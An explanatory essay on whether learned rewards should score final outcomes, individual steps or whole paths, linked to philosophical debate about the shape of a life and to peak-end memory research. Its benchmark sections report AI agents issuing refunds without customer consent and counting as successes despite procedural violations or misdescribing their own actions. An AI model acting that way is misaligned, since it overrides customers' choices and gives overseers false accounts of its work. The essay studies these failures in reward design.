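# Should a Learned Reward Judge Final Outcomes or the Whole Path?

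## What does it mean to reward an outcome, a step or a path?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A reward function scores what the system does, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to earn higher scores. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game by hand, but nobody knows how to write one for most of what people want from an assistant. Developers therefore often fit the function to human judgements. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, and a model trained on their verdicts supplies the scores. This model is called a learned reward, or reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that people define and refine the objective during training in this approach, whereas a designer specifies it in advance in ordinary reinforcement learning.

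A developer who fits such a function has to decide whether it scores the final outcome, scores each step and adds the scores together, or scores the whole course of events at once. Philosophers face a similar choice about human lives. On the additive view, how good a life is for the person living it is the sum of how well each moment goes, regardless of their order. Opponents think that the order of the moments and the connections between them can matter too.

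### One refund, two paths

A customer tells a shop's AI assistant that her new kettle leaks. The assistant offers a refund and asks whether to go ahead. She says yes, and the assistant looks up her payment card and books the refund. In a second case, she asks for a replacement instead, but the assistant still looks up the card and books the refund. The shop's database ends up with the same entry in both cases.

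Some vocabulary makes the difference easier to locate. A *state* is the description of the situation at one moment that goes into the reward. Let it consist here of the database plus the latest message or search result. An *action* is what the assistant does next: ask, look up, book. A *path* is the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish, which papers also call a trajectory or a history:

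s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃

The two refunds share every action and differ only in one state, s₁, which holds the customer's answer. When the assistant books the refund, the latest item is the customer's card record, and at the end it is a booking confirmation, so the final states are identical.

The kettle example is invented, but researchers do test AI agents on similar cases. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer and an AI agent handles shop orders or airline bookings under a written policy. The agent scores 1 if the final database matches the only correct outcome for the task and its replies contain the information the customer needed, such as the figure 54.04 in a task about returning a water bottle. Otherwise it scores 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit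 confirmation and still score 1. They accepted this gap because the check is fast and needs no human judge.

### Three ways of scoring

An **outcome-only reward** depends on the final state and nothing before it:

R(sₙ)

Chess is a clear example of rewarding an outcome. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives a winning position 1, a losing position −1 and every other position 0. In the refund example, the function receives the same input both times, so it must return the same number. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which concerns benchmarks for AI agents, calls this kind of scoring "final-state evaluation". It allows many different paths to count as correct without anyone having to list them in advance, but according to the same paper, it ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

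A **step reward**, or Markov reward, gives a number to each step and adds the numbers up:

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Each term depends only on the current state and action. (Many versions also multiply later terms by a discount factor below 1, so that later rewards count for less.) When the assistant books the refund, its state contains the card record but not the customer's answer, so the term for booking is the same in both refunds. A designer could instead penalize the assistant one step earlier, when the state still contains her answer, for looking up a card after a refusal. But that would equally penalize an assistant that looked up the card and then arranged the replacement she wanted.

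The usual fix is to add a fact about the past to the state, here a line recording whether the customer agreed, and keep it there. The step reward can then give 1 to a booking with consent and −1 to a booking without it. But whatever state the designer chooses, there are some ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable that no step reward captures. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews this result.

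A **path-dependent reward** takes the entire sequence as its input:

U(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ)

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on how robots can learn from human comparisons, first treats a trajectory's reward as the sum of its step rewards, then notes that it need not be a sum. Technical papers often call such rewards non-Markovian. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), for example, the reward at each step is a function of everything that has happened up to that step.

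*EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, includes a path-dependent score. Under its judging instructions, an agent is at fault if it makes a refund, cancellation or other irreversible change without a clear signal that the user wanted that specific action. If the agent's own instructions require confirmation, it must wait for it after looking things up and before changing them. This rule concerns the order of steps, so a judge cannot tell from the final database whether the agent followed it. *EVA-Bench* uses the rule to grade agents, but a developer could use the same verdicts as a training reward.

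Each of the three forms is a special case of the next. The chess reward is a step reward whose terms are all zero until the game ends, and any step reward is a path-dependent reward that can be written as a sum over steps.

### Why "state-based" is ambiguous

People on both sides of the argument sometimes say that a reward should be "about states" or "about histories", but "about states" can mean two different things. The reward can score only the last state, or it can score every state along the way and add up the scores. Research on learning from preferences leaves unclear which of these is meant. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates preferences between actions, between states and between trajectories, and *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts judging a single frame of a video game with judging the full video.

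Suppose a path passes through three states, and someone has scored how good each one is out of ten. The last column below shows one possible path-dependent rule, which adds a bonus of 2 when each state is better than the one before.

| Scores of the three states | Last state only | Sum of all states | Sum, plus 2 for steady improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 9 | 15 | 17 |
| 9, 5, 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
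| 9, 9, 8 | 8 | 26 | 26 |

Scoring the last state ranks the path that climbs from 1 to 9 above one that is excellent nearly throughout. Summing the states reverses that ranking by a wide margin and gives the climb and the decline the same total. Only the rule with a bonus counts every state and also depends on their order.

The philosophical dispute about lives is mostly about the last two columns. The additive view corresponds to the sum, and its critics want something like the bonus. Arguments for or against the additive view therefore don't directly settle whether to score final states.

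A "state" can include more or less of the past. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) treats all the text a language model has read and written so far as its observation at each step. If the state is the whole transcript, the final state contains the path, so a reward that depends only on the final state can do anything a path-dependent reward can. Calling a reward "outcome-only" is therefore informative only when the final state leaves out most of the past, as a shop's database does.

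### How comparisons become a reward

People find it much easier to say which of two samples of behaviour they prefer than to give either an absolute score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a now widely used method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The viewer picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network then learned a reward that would predict these choices.

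The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If S(A) and S(B) are the total scores of two paths, the model predicts:

P(A preferred to B) = exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(B) − S(A)))

Christiano and colleagues compare learned rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so scores of 2 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 12 and 10.

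Suppose 100 people read both refund conversations and 88 prefer the one in which the customer agreed. An untrained model might give both paths a score of 0, which predicts an even split. Training widens the gap between the scores to bring the prediction closer to the data. The model predicts that 73% will prefer the refund with consent when the gap is 1, and 88% when it is 2, which fits the data best.

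Now suppose the developer built the model to receive only the final database. Both refunds have the same final database, so the gap between their rewards is zero whatever the model learns, and its prediction stays at 50%. It would stay there even if all 100 people had preferred consent, because they judged the path, which the model doesn't receive.

In the formula, S can be a score on the final state, a sum over steps or a function of the whole path. Christiano and colleagues chose a sum without discounting, and they remark in a footnote that this could be read as modelling a person who is "indifferent about when things happen" within the clip. The additive view holds something close to this about the moments of a life, but here the assumption is a modelling convenience and the clips last a second or two. They also mention a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations. For the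 Atari games, they moved slightly towards this by giving the reward function the four preceding observations as a small added memory.

### Two reasons to look at the path

A developer might want the reward to cover the path because the path helps in getting or checking a good result. Or the path might matter in itself, so that one way of reaching the same result is better than another. These reasons are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same reward.

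Most researchers who study process supervision, which is feedback on the intermediate steps of a task, justify it by its usefulness. *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026) points out that a score on final answers alone cannot penalise a flawed intermediate action. A wrong answer at the end of a long solution also reveals little about where the solution failed. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) therefore scores each step in a mathematical solution by "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The method has a model continue a partial solution several times and gives the step the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step gets 0.75. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) likewise defines the quality of a step as the probability, given the problem and the steps so far, that the final answer will be correct. Rewards of this kind are given to individual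 steps, but they depend only on how likely the final answer is to be correct.

A reward can also judge whether the step itself is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) looks for the first erroneous step in a solution, and notes that other papers use the same term for a forecast of the final answer. The two judgments can differ because bad reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a model was working out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then correctly arrived at 12.

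An early experiment by Uesato and colleagues on grade-school math problems shows that models with similar rates of wrong answers can differ in how often their steps are faulty. One model learned from worked solutions written by people, and the other learned only from whether its final answers were correct. Their final answers were wrong 22.3% and 23.5% of the time, respectively. But among solutions with correct answers, people found at least one faulty step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. That difference matters little to someone who needs a number and can check it, but a good deal to a student trying to learn the method. The researchers name education as a field where the steps may be "of direct interest".

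One way to tell the reasons apart is to hold the result fixed and suppose that it is known. Van Roy's chess player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win, so once the game is won, the player has no reason to regret losing the queen. To test whether the customer's consent is like the queen, suppose the assistant books the refund without asking, and a refund turns out to be what she wanted. If asking was only a way to find out what she wanted, nothing went wrong this time, although the omission is still a warning about how the assistant will treat the next customer. If the decision was hers to make, the assistant wronged her even though she got what she would have chosen.

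A reward's formula does not show whether steps are rewarded because they matter in themselves or because they are evidence about the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for training models to write code. The method rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct. Two correct programs can therefore earn different rewards, as they would if the reasoning mattered in itself, but the paper presents this kind of learned feedback as a supplement to sparse checks on results. The distinction matters when those checks improve. A perfect test of the finished program would remove much of the need to inspect the reasoning as evidence, but the customer's consent would still be needed however well the database could be tested.

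Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, do not let a good result make up for a bad procedure. They ran three AI models on τ-bench and disqualified any success in which the agent failed one of six checks. One check is for procedural violations, meaning breaches of a required or forbidden step, whether or not the final result is correct. The others ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, answered the customer's questions, and accurately described the policy, the data and its own actions. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the task domain. An AI judge made the finer decisions, and the violations include misstating the policy or the customer's data as well as acting without permission, so the figures don't measure missing consent in particular. The figures also don't settle which reason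 for judging the procedure applies. Cao and colleagues defend the rule by citing the risks of deploying such agents where payments and personal data are at stake, which is a concern about later results, but the rule disqualifies a success that fails a check even when no harm follows.

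## Is a life better for getting better?

In the essay "Goods and Lives" (1982), the philosopher Michael Slote compares two politicians. One spends his early career out of power, then wins office, does a lot of good and dies in old age, still at work. The other wins the same office in his youth and also does a lot of good, but loses power while still young and never regains it. Slote thinks most people would immediately consider the first man more fortunate.

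Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, gives a more general version. One life starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, has setbacks in early adulthood, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. Velleman matches every moment in one life with an equally good moment in the other, so the totals are the same. He thinks the life that improves will still seem better to most people.

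If the additive view is right, equal totals make the two lives equally good. Velleman argues only that it is reasonable to think the uphill life is better, and that the additive view rules this out in advance. A defender of the additive view can resist even this modest premise, since people often reasonably entertain ideas that turn out to be impossible.

He also uses childhood to argue against the additive view. On that view, every good year raises the lowest total that a life could end with, and every bad year lowers the highest. But nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and thinks that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of a normal life comes after the first fifteen years, so the final total could still be almost anything.

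Perhaps people who prefer the uphill life haven't accepted that the totals are equal. Fred Feldman, one of the best-known defenders of the additive view, suspects that they tacitly add the pleasure of watching things improve to the uphill life. Gil Hersch and Daniel Weltman have since developed other explanations of the preference that fit the additive view. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) tries to remove that pleasure from the comparison. He compares O. J. Simpson, who went from football stardom to prison, with an invented mirror image, J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. Even if Simpson never thinks about his lost fame and minds only that he is in jail, Dorsey thinks that Nospmis's life has something good in it that Simpson's lacks.

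### Three claims about moments

Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, separates three claims that usually travel together under the name of atomism:

1. Momentary well-being is the basic fact, and the value of longer periods derives from it.
2. How well someone is doing at a moment doesn't depend on anything that happens at another time.
3. The value of a period is a simple function of the values of its moments, such as their sum or average, and ignores their order.

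A holist denies at least one of these. If w₁ is a person's well-being in the first period of life, w₂ in the second, and so on, the additive view says that the value of the whole life is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The formula doesn't specify what each w depends on. Someone could accept it and still think that a success at sixty changes how good things were at thirty. That person would be a holist who holds the additive view and rejects only the second claim.

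In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Fletcher divides the main holists into two groups. Velleman, Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm hold that how good a moment is doesn't depend on other times, but that the order or pattern of moments can add value to the whole life. Dorsey and Antti Kauppinen hold that events at other times can affect how good a moment was.

The second claim is most natural for hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good for people in itself. Feldman builds up a life's value from tiny facts, such as that someone is happy to degree +12 at noon on a particular day. Raibley explains that each of these basic facts must have the same value in every context. If undeserved happiness were worthless, for example, the basic facts would have to include both how happy someone is and whether they deserve it.

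Velleman accepts the second claim, though he does not take a hedonist view here, because of how people talk about the past. When someone has a hard youth and later achieves everything they hoped for, we may say that adulthood made up for it, but not that the youth wasn't so bad after all.

### Timing or meaning?

Slote explained the case of the two politicians by saying that goods count for more when they come late. Velleman tests this by imagining that one of the politicians must choose, without knowing about the rest of his life, whether to have ten years of success in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician wouldn't care, and that he might reasonably prefer to enjoy them young. He forms a strong preference only when he learns that the late decade would complete a slow ascent and the early one would come before a collapse.

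The direction of the trend isn't the whole explanation either. Suppose the politician's years of struggle end when he wins the lottery and retires early, and this leaves him exactly as well off as winning the election would have. A graph of his well-being would look the same in both cases. But he would have earned the election victory through his struggle, which would make those years a good investment, while the lottery win would make them pointless.

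Velleman's best-known example compares two lives. In one, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, and you quickly and happily remarry. In the other, the first marriage matures after the same ten years and becomes happy. On any given day, you are equally well off in both lives. But in the first you regard the bad decade as a dead loss, and in the second as the foundation of your happiness. Velleman thinks the second life may well be better.

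Velleman adds a second wish to answer the objection that the repaired marriage is better simply because it fulfils a wish that the divorce frustrates. Throughout the ten bad years, you also wanted just as strongly to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending now fulfils one wish and frustrates the other. He still prefers the repaired marriage, because you had worked for it and had only daydreamed about leaving. The revised case separates effort from desire, but it relies on the reader sharing one more intuition.

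Velleman makes a similar point about learning from misfortune. Someone who has been through a tragedy might learn a lesson from it, or might learn something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. If only the total matters, the two lessons offset the loss equally, and a person urged to learn from a tragedy could sensibly answer, "No, I think I'll read a book instead." Most people think that learning from the tragedy itself would do something more. Velleman argues that it also redeems the loss, by changing the tragedy's place in the person's life. The difference can't be that the tragedy gains value as a means to the lesson, which is then added to the lesson's own value, because then we ought to pursue every goal by the longest possible route.

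Velleman concludes that no formula can compute a life's value from amounts of momentary well-being, even if it accounts for their order. Some people judge whether a distribution of wealth is just by its proportions alone, which they can work out from the amounts. Others ask whether people deserve their shares, which depends on what those people did. Velleman thinks a life's value is like justice in this second sense.

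The election and the lottery support this conclusion well, since both involve the same amounts in the same order. Velleman also suggests that some bad turns in a life may be impossible to make up for with any amount of happiness before or after. The examples don't establish this, because a life's value could be its total happiness plus a separate amount for how its events relate to one another, and then enough happiness would always compensate for a bad story.

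### Extra weight on the prime, on change or on the end

Slote also argued that success and failure in maturity count for more than those in childhood or old age. Piper (1986), in *Review of Michael Slote's Goods and Virtues*, replies that we may care more about maturity because of what usually happens in it. If human powers were at their height between the ages of two and five, as Piper says dogs' are, we might instead value what people achieved at that age.

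Piper makes a similar point about the two politicians. We may imagine that faith in his own ability consoled the late bloomer during his early failures, and that growing self-doubt made the other man's decline worse. The reaction can change with the career. An athlete who peaks early can happily go on to run a restaurant, while a mathematician who fails for decades may be too damaged for a late success to make up for it. Cahn and Vitrano (2025), in *The Trajectory of a Life*, suggest asking students whether they would turn down a career as a famous athlete or film star, since such fame usually comes early and fades. But a student could accept such a career and still, without contradiction, wish that the fame came later, because it might be worth having despite its timing.

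Glasgow and Kamm think that change matters in itself. Glasgow holds that dropping from a high level of well-being to a low one is bad for you in addition to the badness of being at the low level, and that rising is good in the same way. He compares two years. In one, you start out lonely and unemployed and end up in love and happily employed, and in the other the order is reversed. You gain or lose the job and the relationship purely by luck, and everything else is equal. Glasgow prefers the year that improves. Kamm agrees that rising is better than falling, even when the good times redeem the bad ones to the same extent in both lives.

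A simple formula helps to show what this view implies. Suppose that each unit of well-being gained from one period to the next adds a fixed amount k to the value of the life, and each unit lost takes k away. A rise followed by an equal fall then cancels out, so only the difference between the first and last levels remains:

W = w₁ + … + wₙ + k(wₙ − w₁)

On this version, a high ending earns a bonus and a high beginning incurs a penalty. Glasgow's full view may be more complicated.

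Fletcher keeps the bonus but drops the penalty. On his account, how well someone is doing at the very end of life counts for more than how well they are doing at any other time:

W = w₁ + … + wₙ + m·wₙ

Fletcher uses "the end" to mean the last stretch of conscious experience, perhaps only the final hours. He asks us to imagine that we have one dose of painkiller and two strangers in equally terrible pain, one dying and the other in the middle of life. He thinks we have at least some extra reason to help the dying one. He also compares lives to novels, which a bad ending can ruin more easily than a bad middle chapter. The comparison makes his view less surprising, but it can't show that lives are like novels in this respect.

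If the end of a life gets extra weight, living longer can lower the life's score even when the added time is worth living. Suppose the last period counts three times (m = 2). A life with one period at 5 and a last period at 8 scores 5 + 24 = 29. If the person lives another period at 2, which is still worth living, the score falls to 5 + 8 + 6 = 19. Fletcher accepts this uncomfortable consequence and points out that some people would rather die fully aware than become unresponsive and have a few more days of simple physical pleasure.

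### Can later events change how good a moment was?

Dorsey agrees with Velleman that improvement usually matters because of how the events in a life fit together, and he sees an upward slope as a sign of successful long-term projects. But he denies that this refutes the additive view. He imagines someone who wanders into the ceremony for the Heisman Trophy, the award for the outstanding player in American college football, and happens to win. The moment would be good for that person, but surely not as good as for a player who had trained for years. If so, how good a moment is can depend on what happens at other times. Simpson did win the Heisman, and Dorsey thinks even that moment was less good for him because it became part of the story of his downfall. Once the value of each moment reflects its place in the life, a simple sum of those values can account for how the life fits together.

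Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, works out a view of this kind in detail. He gives each event in a life a narrative value:

narrative value = contribution to the person's goals × worth of those goals × how far the person deserves to succeed

The narrative value of the whole life is the sum of these values, and it counts alongside ordinary goods such as pleasure. Kauppinen uses "desert" to mean how much the person exercised their own abilities, such as intelligence and self-control. He admits that nobody knows how to measure the three factors and calls the formula a heuristic.

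He applies it to two writers, Bill and Steve, whom he takes from the philosopher Simon Keller. Both want to write and publish a novel. Bill succeeds, while Steve gives up but wins the lottery and becomes just as happy. Suppose a year of Bill's work contributes 0.5 to a goal worth 10, and he deserves success to degree 0.8. That year then has a narrative value of 4. A year of Steve's work has a value of 0, however hard he tried, because it contributed nothing to his goal. Someone who devotes a lifetime to counting blades of grass also scores close to 0, because the goal is worth so little.

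Because an event's contribution depends on what happens later, Kauppinen has to accept that success can raise the value of years already past. Ben Bradley, another defender of the additive view, thinks this leads to strange advice. Suppose Don has been married for twenty years, with many struggles. He could stay, or he could leave for someone with whom the rest of his life would go slightly better. If staying would make the past twenty years more worthwhile, it might give him the better life as a whole but the worse future. Bradley doesn't see why Don would be imprudent to choose the better future.

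Kauppinen answers with an imaginary man, "Martin Luther Bling", whose life matches Martin Luther King's until 1966. Bling then sells his name to advertisers and opens a segregated theme park, which undoes much of what he achieved. His last three years are more comfortable than King's, but Kauppinen thinks his life is worse for him overall. It is hard to tell how much of this reaction is about what is good for Bling, since he also betrays a great cause and harms other people. In Don's case, Kauppinen says the answer depends partly on how much Don himself cares about his life as a whole and how strong his psychological ties to his past are.

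Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, argues that Dorsey has not shown enough to save the additive view. The Heisman example suggests that the connections between events can affect how good a moment is. But the additive view also requires that these connections have no other effect on the value of the life. If they also add value to the life directly, the sum of its moments will not equal its total value.

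The Heisman winner is also an easier case than most, because his training came before his victory. Brown supposes that the trophy goes to the winner's head, and a year later he behaves so insufferably at an anniversary party that he loses all his friends. It seems odd to say that losing them made him less well off while he was holding the trophy. If it did, nobody could know how well they were doing at any moment until their life was over.

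Brown then returns to the pair of lives that started the debate and asks whether their equal totals already include the value of how events fit together. If they don't, adding that value makes the totals unequal, and the additive view can explain why one life is better. If they do, the additive view implies that the lives are equally good, which contradicts the reaction that Dorsey set out to explain. Dorsey could say that only the other goods are equal. Brown allows this, but notes that describing the example this way assumes Dorsey's view, so the example can't be evidence for it.

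These objections make Dorsey's position less attractive, but Brown grants that they don't show it is inconsistent. Dorsey points out that his view need not rank any two whole lives differently from Velleman's. The dispute matters most to someone who wants to know how good a moment is while it is happening.

### Cases that pull the accounts apart

Comparing the uphill and downhill lives can't show which of these explanations is right, because the uphill life usually has the better story, the better ending and more gains. A useful test changes one of these and holds the others fixed.

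Amy Berg objects to narrative views by comparing Andy, a dock worker who rises to lead his national union, with Crystal, who tries many jobs and hobbies and enjoys them all. Berg thinks Crystal's life can be just as good, although its story is much less unified. Kauppinen, in *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, replies that the two lives also differ in other goods, such as variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the story. He adds that a good life story doesn't need a single theme and can contain very different projects, as long as earlier ones contribute to later ones, as when a soldier's experiences make him a better teacher.

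The table applies four explanations to cases that separate them better. Except in the last row, the totals of momentary well-being are equal.

| Case | Prime of life | Gains and losses | Narrative | Extra weight on the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two children die very young, one as life was improving and one as it was declining | No difference | Improving life is better | No difference | Improving life is better |
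| Two people feel nothing but machine-made pleasure, rising for one and falling for the other | Depends when the prime falls | Rising pleasure is better | No difference | Rising pleasure is better |
| Happiness follows a repaired marriage or a new one | No difference | No difference | Repaired marriage is better | No difference |
| Parents move somewhere duller only to give their child's life a lower start | No reason to move | Some reason to move | No reason, unless the dullness helps later | No reason to move |

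Fletcher argues against narrative views using the case of children with life-limiting conditions. Such a child may die too young to have any long-term projects, but it still seems better if the child's life improves than if it gets worse. Elizabeth Harman put a similar problem to Kauppinen, involving two gay men. One lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance and the other through the reverse, though neither does anything to bring the change about. Kauppinen agrees that the first life seems preferable. He suggests that people who identify with a group may share in the group's story, but he calls this speculative. It also wouldn't explain the children's case, so narrative is probably not the whole reason that improvement seems better.

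Dorsey uses his pleasure machines to argue the opposite. If a computer gives someone nothing but bare pleasure for an entire life, it is hard to see why the order of the pleasures should matter. He reaches the same conclusion about two successful lives that differ only in whether the pleasure of a weekly glass of wine slowly grows or fades. The wine example is weaker evidence, because such a small improvement might add a value too small to notice. Fletcher thinks the machine example is misleading because a life without pain is so strange. If the machine also produces pain, he says, it seems worse for the pain to come at the end than at the beginning.

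Dorsey also asks about a single weekend. You could watch football with friends on Friday and have a hangover until Sunday, or start with the hangover and watch the game on Sunday. He doesn't think the second weekend is better, although it improves. Glasgow accepts that it is better. Fletcher replies that a weekend is only part of a life, and that we don't give special weight to the last page of every chapter in a novel.

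The fourth case tests whether improvement is worth a loss of well-being. Fletcher imagines parents who leave Nice Town for Underwhelming Town so that their child's life will have an upward slope. He thinks they have no reason at all to do this. Glasgow has suggested that the value of a slope might always be smaller than the difference between its ends, so the move would never be worthwhile. Fletcher finds this ad hoc, because even the smallest loss of well-being would then outweigh the value of improvement.

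Valuing improvement needn't favor spoiling a childhood, as the formula for gains and losses shows. With k at ½, a life with three periods at 5 scores 15. Lowering the first period to 3 cuts the total to 13 and adds a bonus of 1, for a score of 14, so spoiling the childhood makes the life worse. The same holds for any k below 1. But improvement can do more than break ties. With k still at ½, a life that goes 3, 5, 7 scores 15 + 2 = 17, while one that goes 7, 5, 4 scores 16 − 1.5 = 14.5, so the improving life scores higher despite its smaller total. Fletcher can still say that the parents would have some reason to move, even if they had better reasons not to, and that this alone is hard to believe.

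His objection is weaker against narrative views. A dull childhood doesn't improve the story of a life unless it helps the child later, for instance by teaching patience. If it does help, it is no longer strange to think it has some value.

Fletcher's own account also needs a test. One test would swap only the final hours of Slote's two politicians, so that the successful one dies in pain and the forgotten one dies content, and adjust an ordinary day earlier in each life to keep the totals equal. If the ending were the whole explanation, people should now think the forgotten politician was more fortunate, but I doubt that many would.

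Fletcher allows that endings may still matter alongside other things. He asks a dog owner to choose between two vets. One gives a painful vaccination in midlife and a painless death, and the other gives a painless vaccination and a painful death. The dog immediately forgets the pain of the vaccination, but Fletcher thinks the owner has some reason to choose the painless death. Kauppinen sees no reason to think that an unhappy puppyhood followed by a happy adulthood is better for a dog than the opposite order. Both could be right, since Fletcher's case concerns the last few minutes of life and Kauppinen's concerns whole stages of it.

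The third case remains the best evidence for narrative views, because no weighting of the other kinds can distinguish the two marriages. But the case doesn't show that "story" is the right word for the difference. In *Narrative, Self-Realization, and the Shape of a Life*, Clark argues against making narrative central and favours the idea that people realise their capacities over time.

### What an evaluator would have to know

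Suppose an evaluator has a dated record of how well off someone was at every moment from birth to death. An atomist who adds up the moments could keep only a running total. An evaluator who gives extra weight to the prime of life would also need to know when the person matured. An evaluator who counts gains and losses would need to compare each level with the one before it. An evaluator who gives extra weight to the end would need to know which entry was the last, and might not find out until the person died.

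A narrative view needs more information than a record of this kind contains. The entries for the election and the lottery are identical, just as the shop's database was identical after both refunds. The evaluator has to know what the person was trying to do, whether the early efforts led to the later success, and how much of it was luck. On Kauppinen's view, the evaluator must also judge whether the goals were worth pursuing. Connie Rosati, as Raibley describes her position, thinks what matters is how people understand their own stories, so the evaluator would have to ask them.

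Narrative views also differ over whether later events can change how well someone was doing earlier. On Velleman's view, the value of the story belongs to the life as a whole, so the evaluator can record how well someone is doing at thirty and never revise it. On Kauppinen's view, the evaluator may need to correct that record when the person is sixty, or even after they are dead. For example, if a project succeeds only after its founder's death, his view implies that the founder was better off during the years spent working on it.

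## Are judgements about whole lives evidence of value or of bias?

Most of the evidence against the additive view comes from people's reactions to imagined lives. Developers rely on similar evidence when they fit a learned reward to people's choices between paths. If people favour a path that ends well because it is better, the learned reward reflects something about value. But if they favour it because the ending is the part they remember, a system trained on that reward will learn to produce good endings that don't make the path any better.

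### More pain and a better memory

A painful episode should get worse if it lasts longer, even if the extra pain is mild. The additive view implies this, because every extra moment of pain lowers the total. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call this rule temporal monotonicity and consider it as compelling as a principle of logic.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether 32 male students would break the rule. In a short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, he held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. Most students found the warmer water less painful but still unpleasant. When they had to choose a trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

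The students also turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it then fell by 2.65. Suppose that people remember an episode as the average of its worst moment and its last moment, and that the worst moment came at 60 seconds:

short trial: (8.44 + 8.44) / 2 = 8.44

long trial: (8.34 + 5.69) / 2 ≈ 7.0

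The long trial then seems milder, although it contains more pain. Psychologists call this the peak-end pattern, and they use the term "duration neglect" for people's disregard of how long an episode lasted. The pattern also fits the differences between students. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly.

Kahneman and colleagues regard the preference as a mistake. Nothing the students said suggested that the long trial had an advantage that made up for the extra pain, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. The students also tended to say that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which is false, since it included everything in the short trial and more. Yet on average they judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, so they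 had the information but didn't use it.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried to use the pattern in a randomised trial with 682 patients. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For about half the patients, the doctor left the tip of the camera resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Average pain in the last three minutes was 1.7 out of 10 for these patients and 2.5 for the rest. Afterwards, the patients with the extended procedure rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others. Over the next few years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the other group came back for another colonoscopy. That difference could easily be chance, though it became statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for medical history and findings.

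However, average pain predicted what patients remembered better than pain at the end did. The correlation with their ratings was 0.56 for average pain, 0.44 for the worst pain, 0.33 for pain in the last three minutes and only 0.10 for duration. A mild ending also lowers the average, so we can't tell from this trial or the cold-water experiment how much of the effect came from the mild part being last. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) reports that average, peak and final ratings each helped to predict how people remembered a demanding mental task, while the running total did not. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that the final moment has a special effect.

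### Extra years and late news

The pattern may not hold over longer periods. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews evidence that peaks and endings lose their influence on people's memories between three and seven weeks after an event. When people look back on a whole day, how they felt on average best predicts their judgement of it, and they largely ignore how it ended.

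People who judge written descriptions of lives give the ending a lot of weight. In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same kind of life with some mildly pleasant years added. They named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some moderately bad years, an effect the researchers named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet writer who survived the labour camps.

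An invented example shows how averaging could produce both results. Thirty years at 9 total 270 and average 9. Adding five years at 4 raises the total to 290 but lowers the average to about 8.3. For a terrible life, with the same numbers below zero, the extra years make the total worse but the average better. Averaging would give the same answer wherever the extra years came, but Diener and colleagues found a weaker effect when they put them in the middle of the life, so people were also giving extra weight to the end.

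Someone may rate the shorter life higher because they overlooked the good in the added years. That would be the cold-water mistake on a larger scale. But they may also have considered that good and still think the ending matters more. Fletcher knowingly accepts the same result as a consequence of his view of endings.

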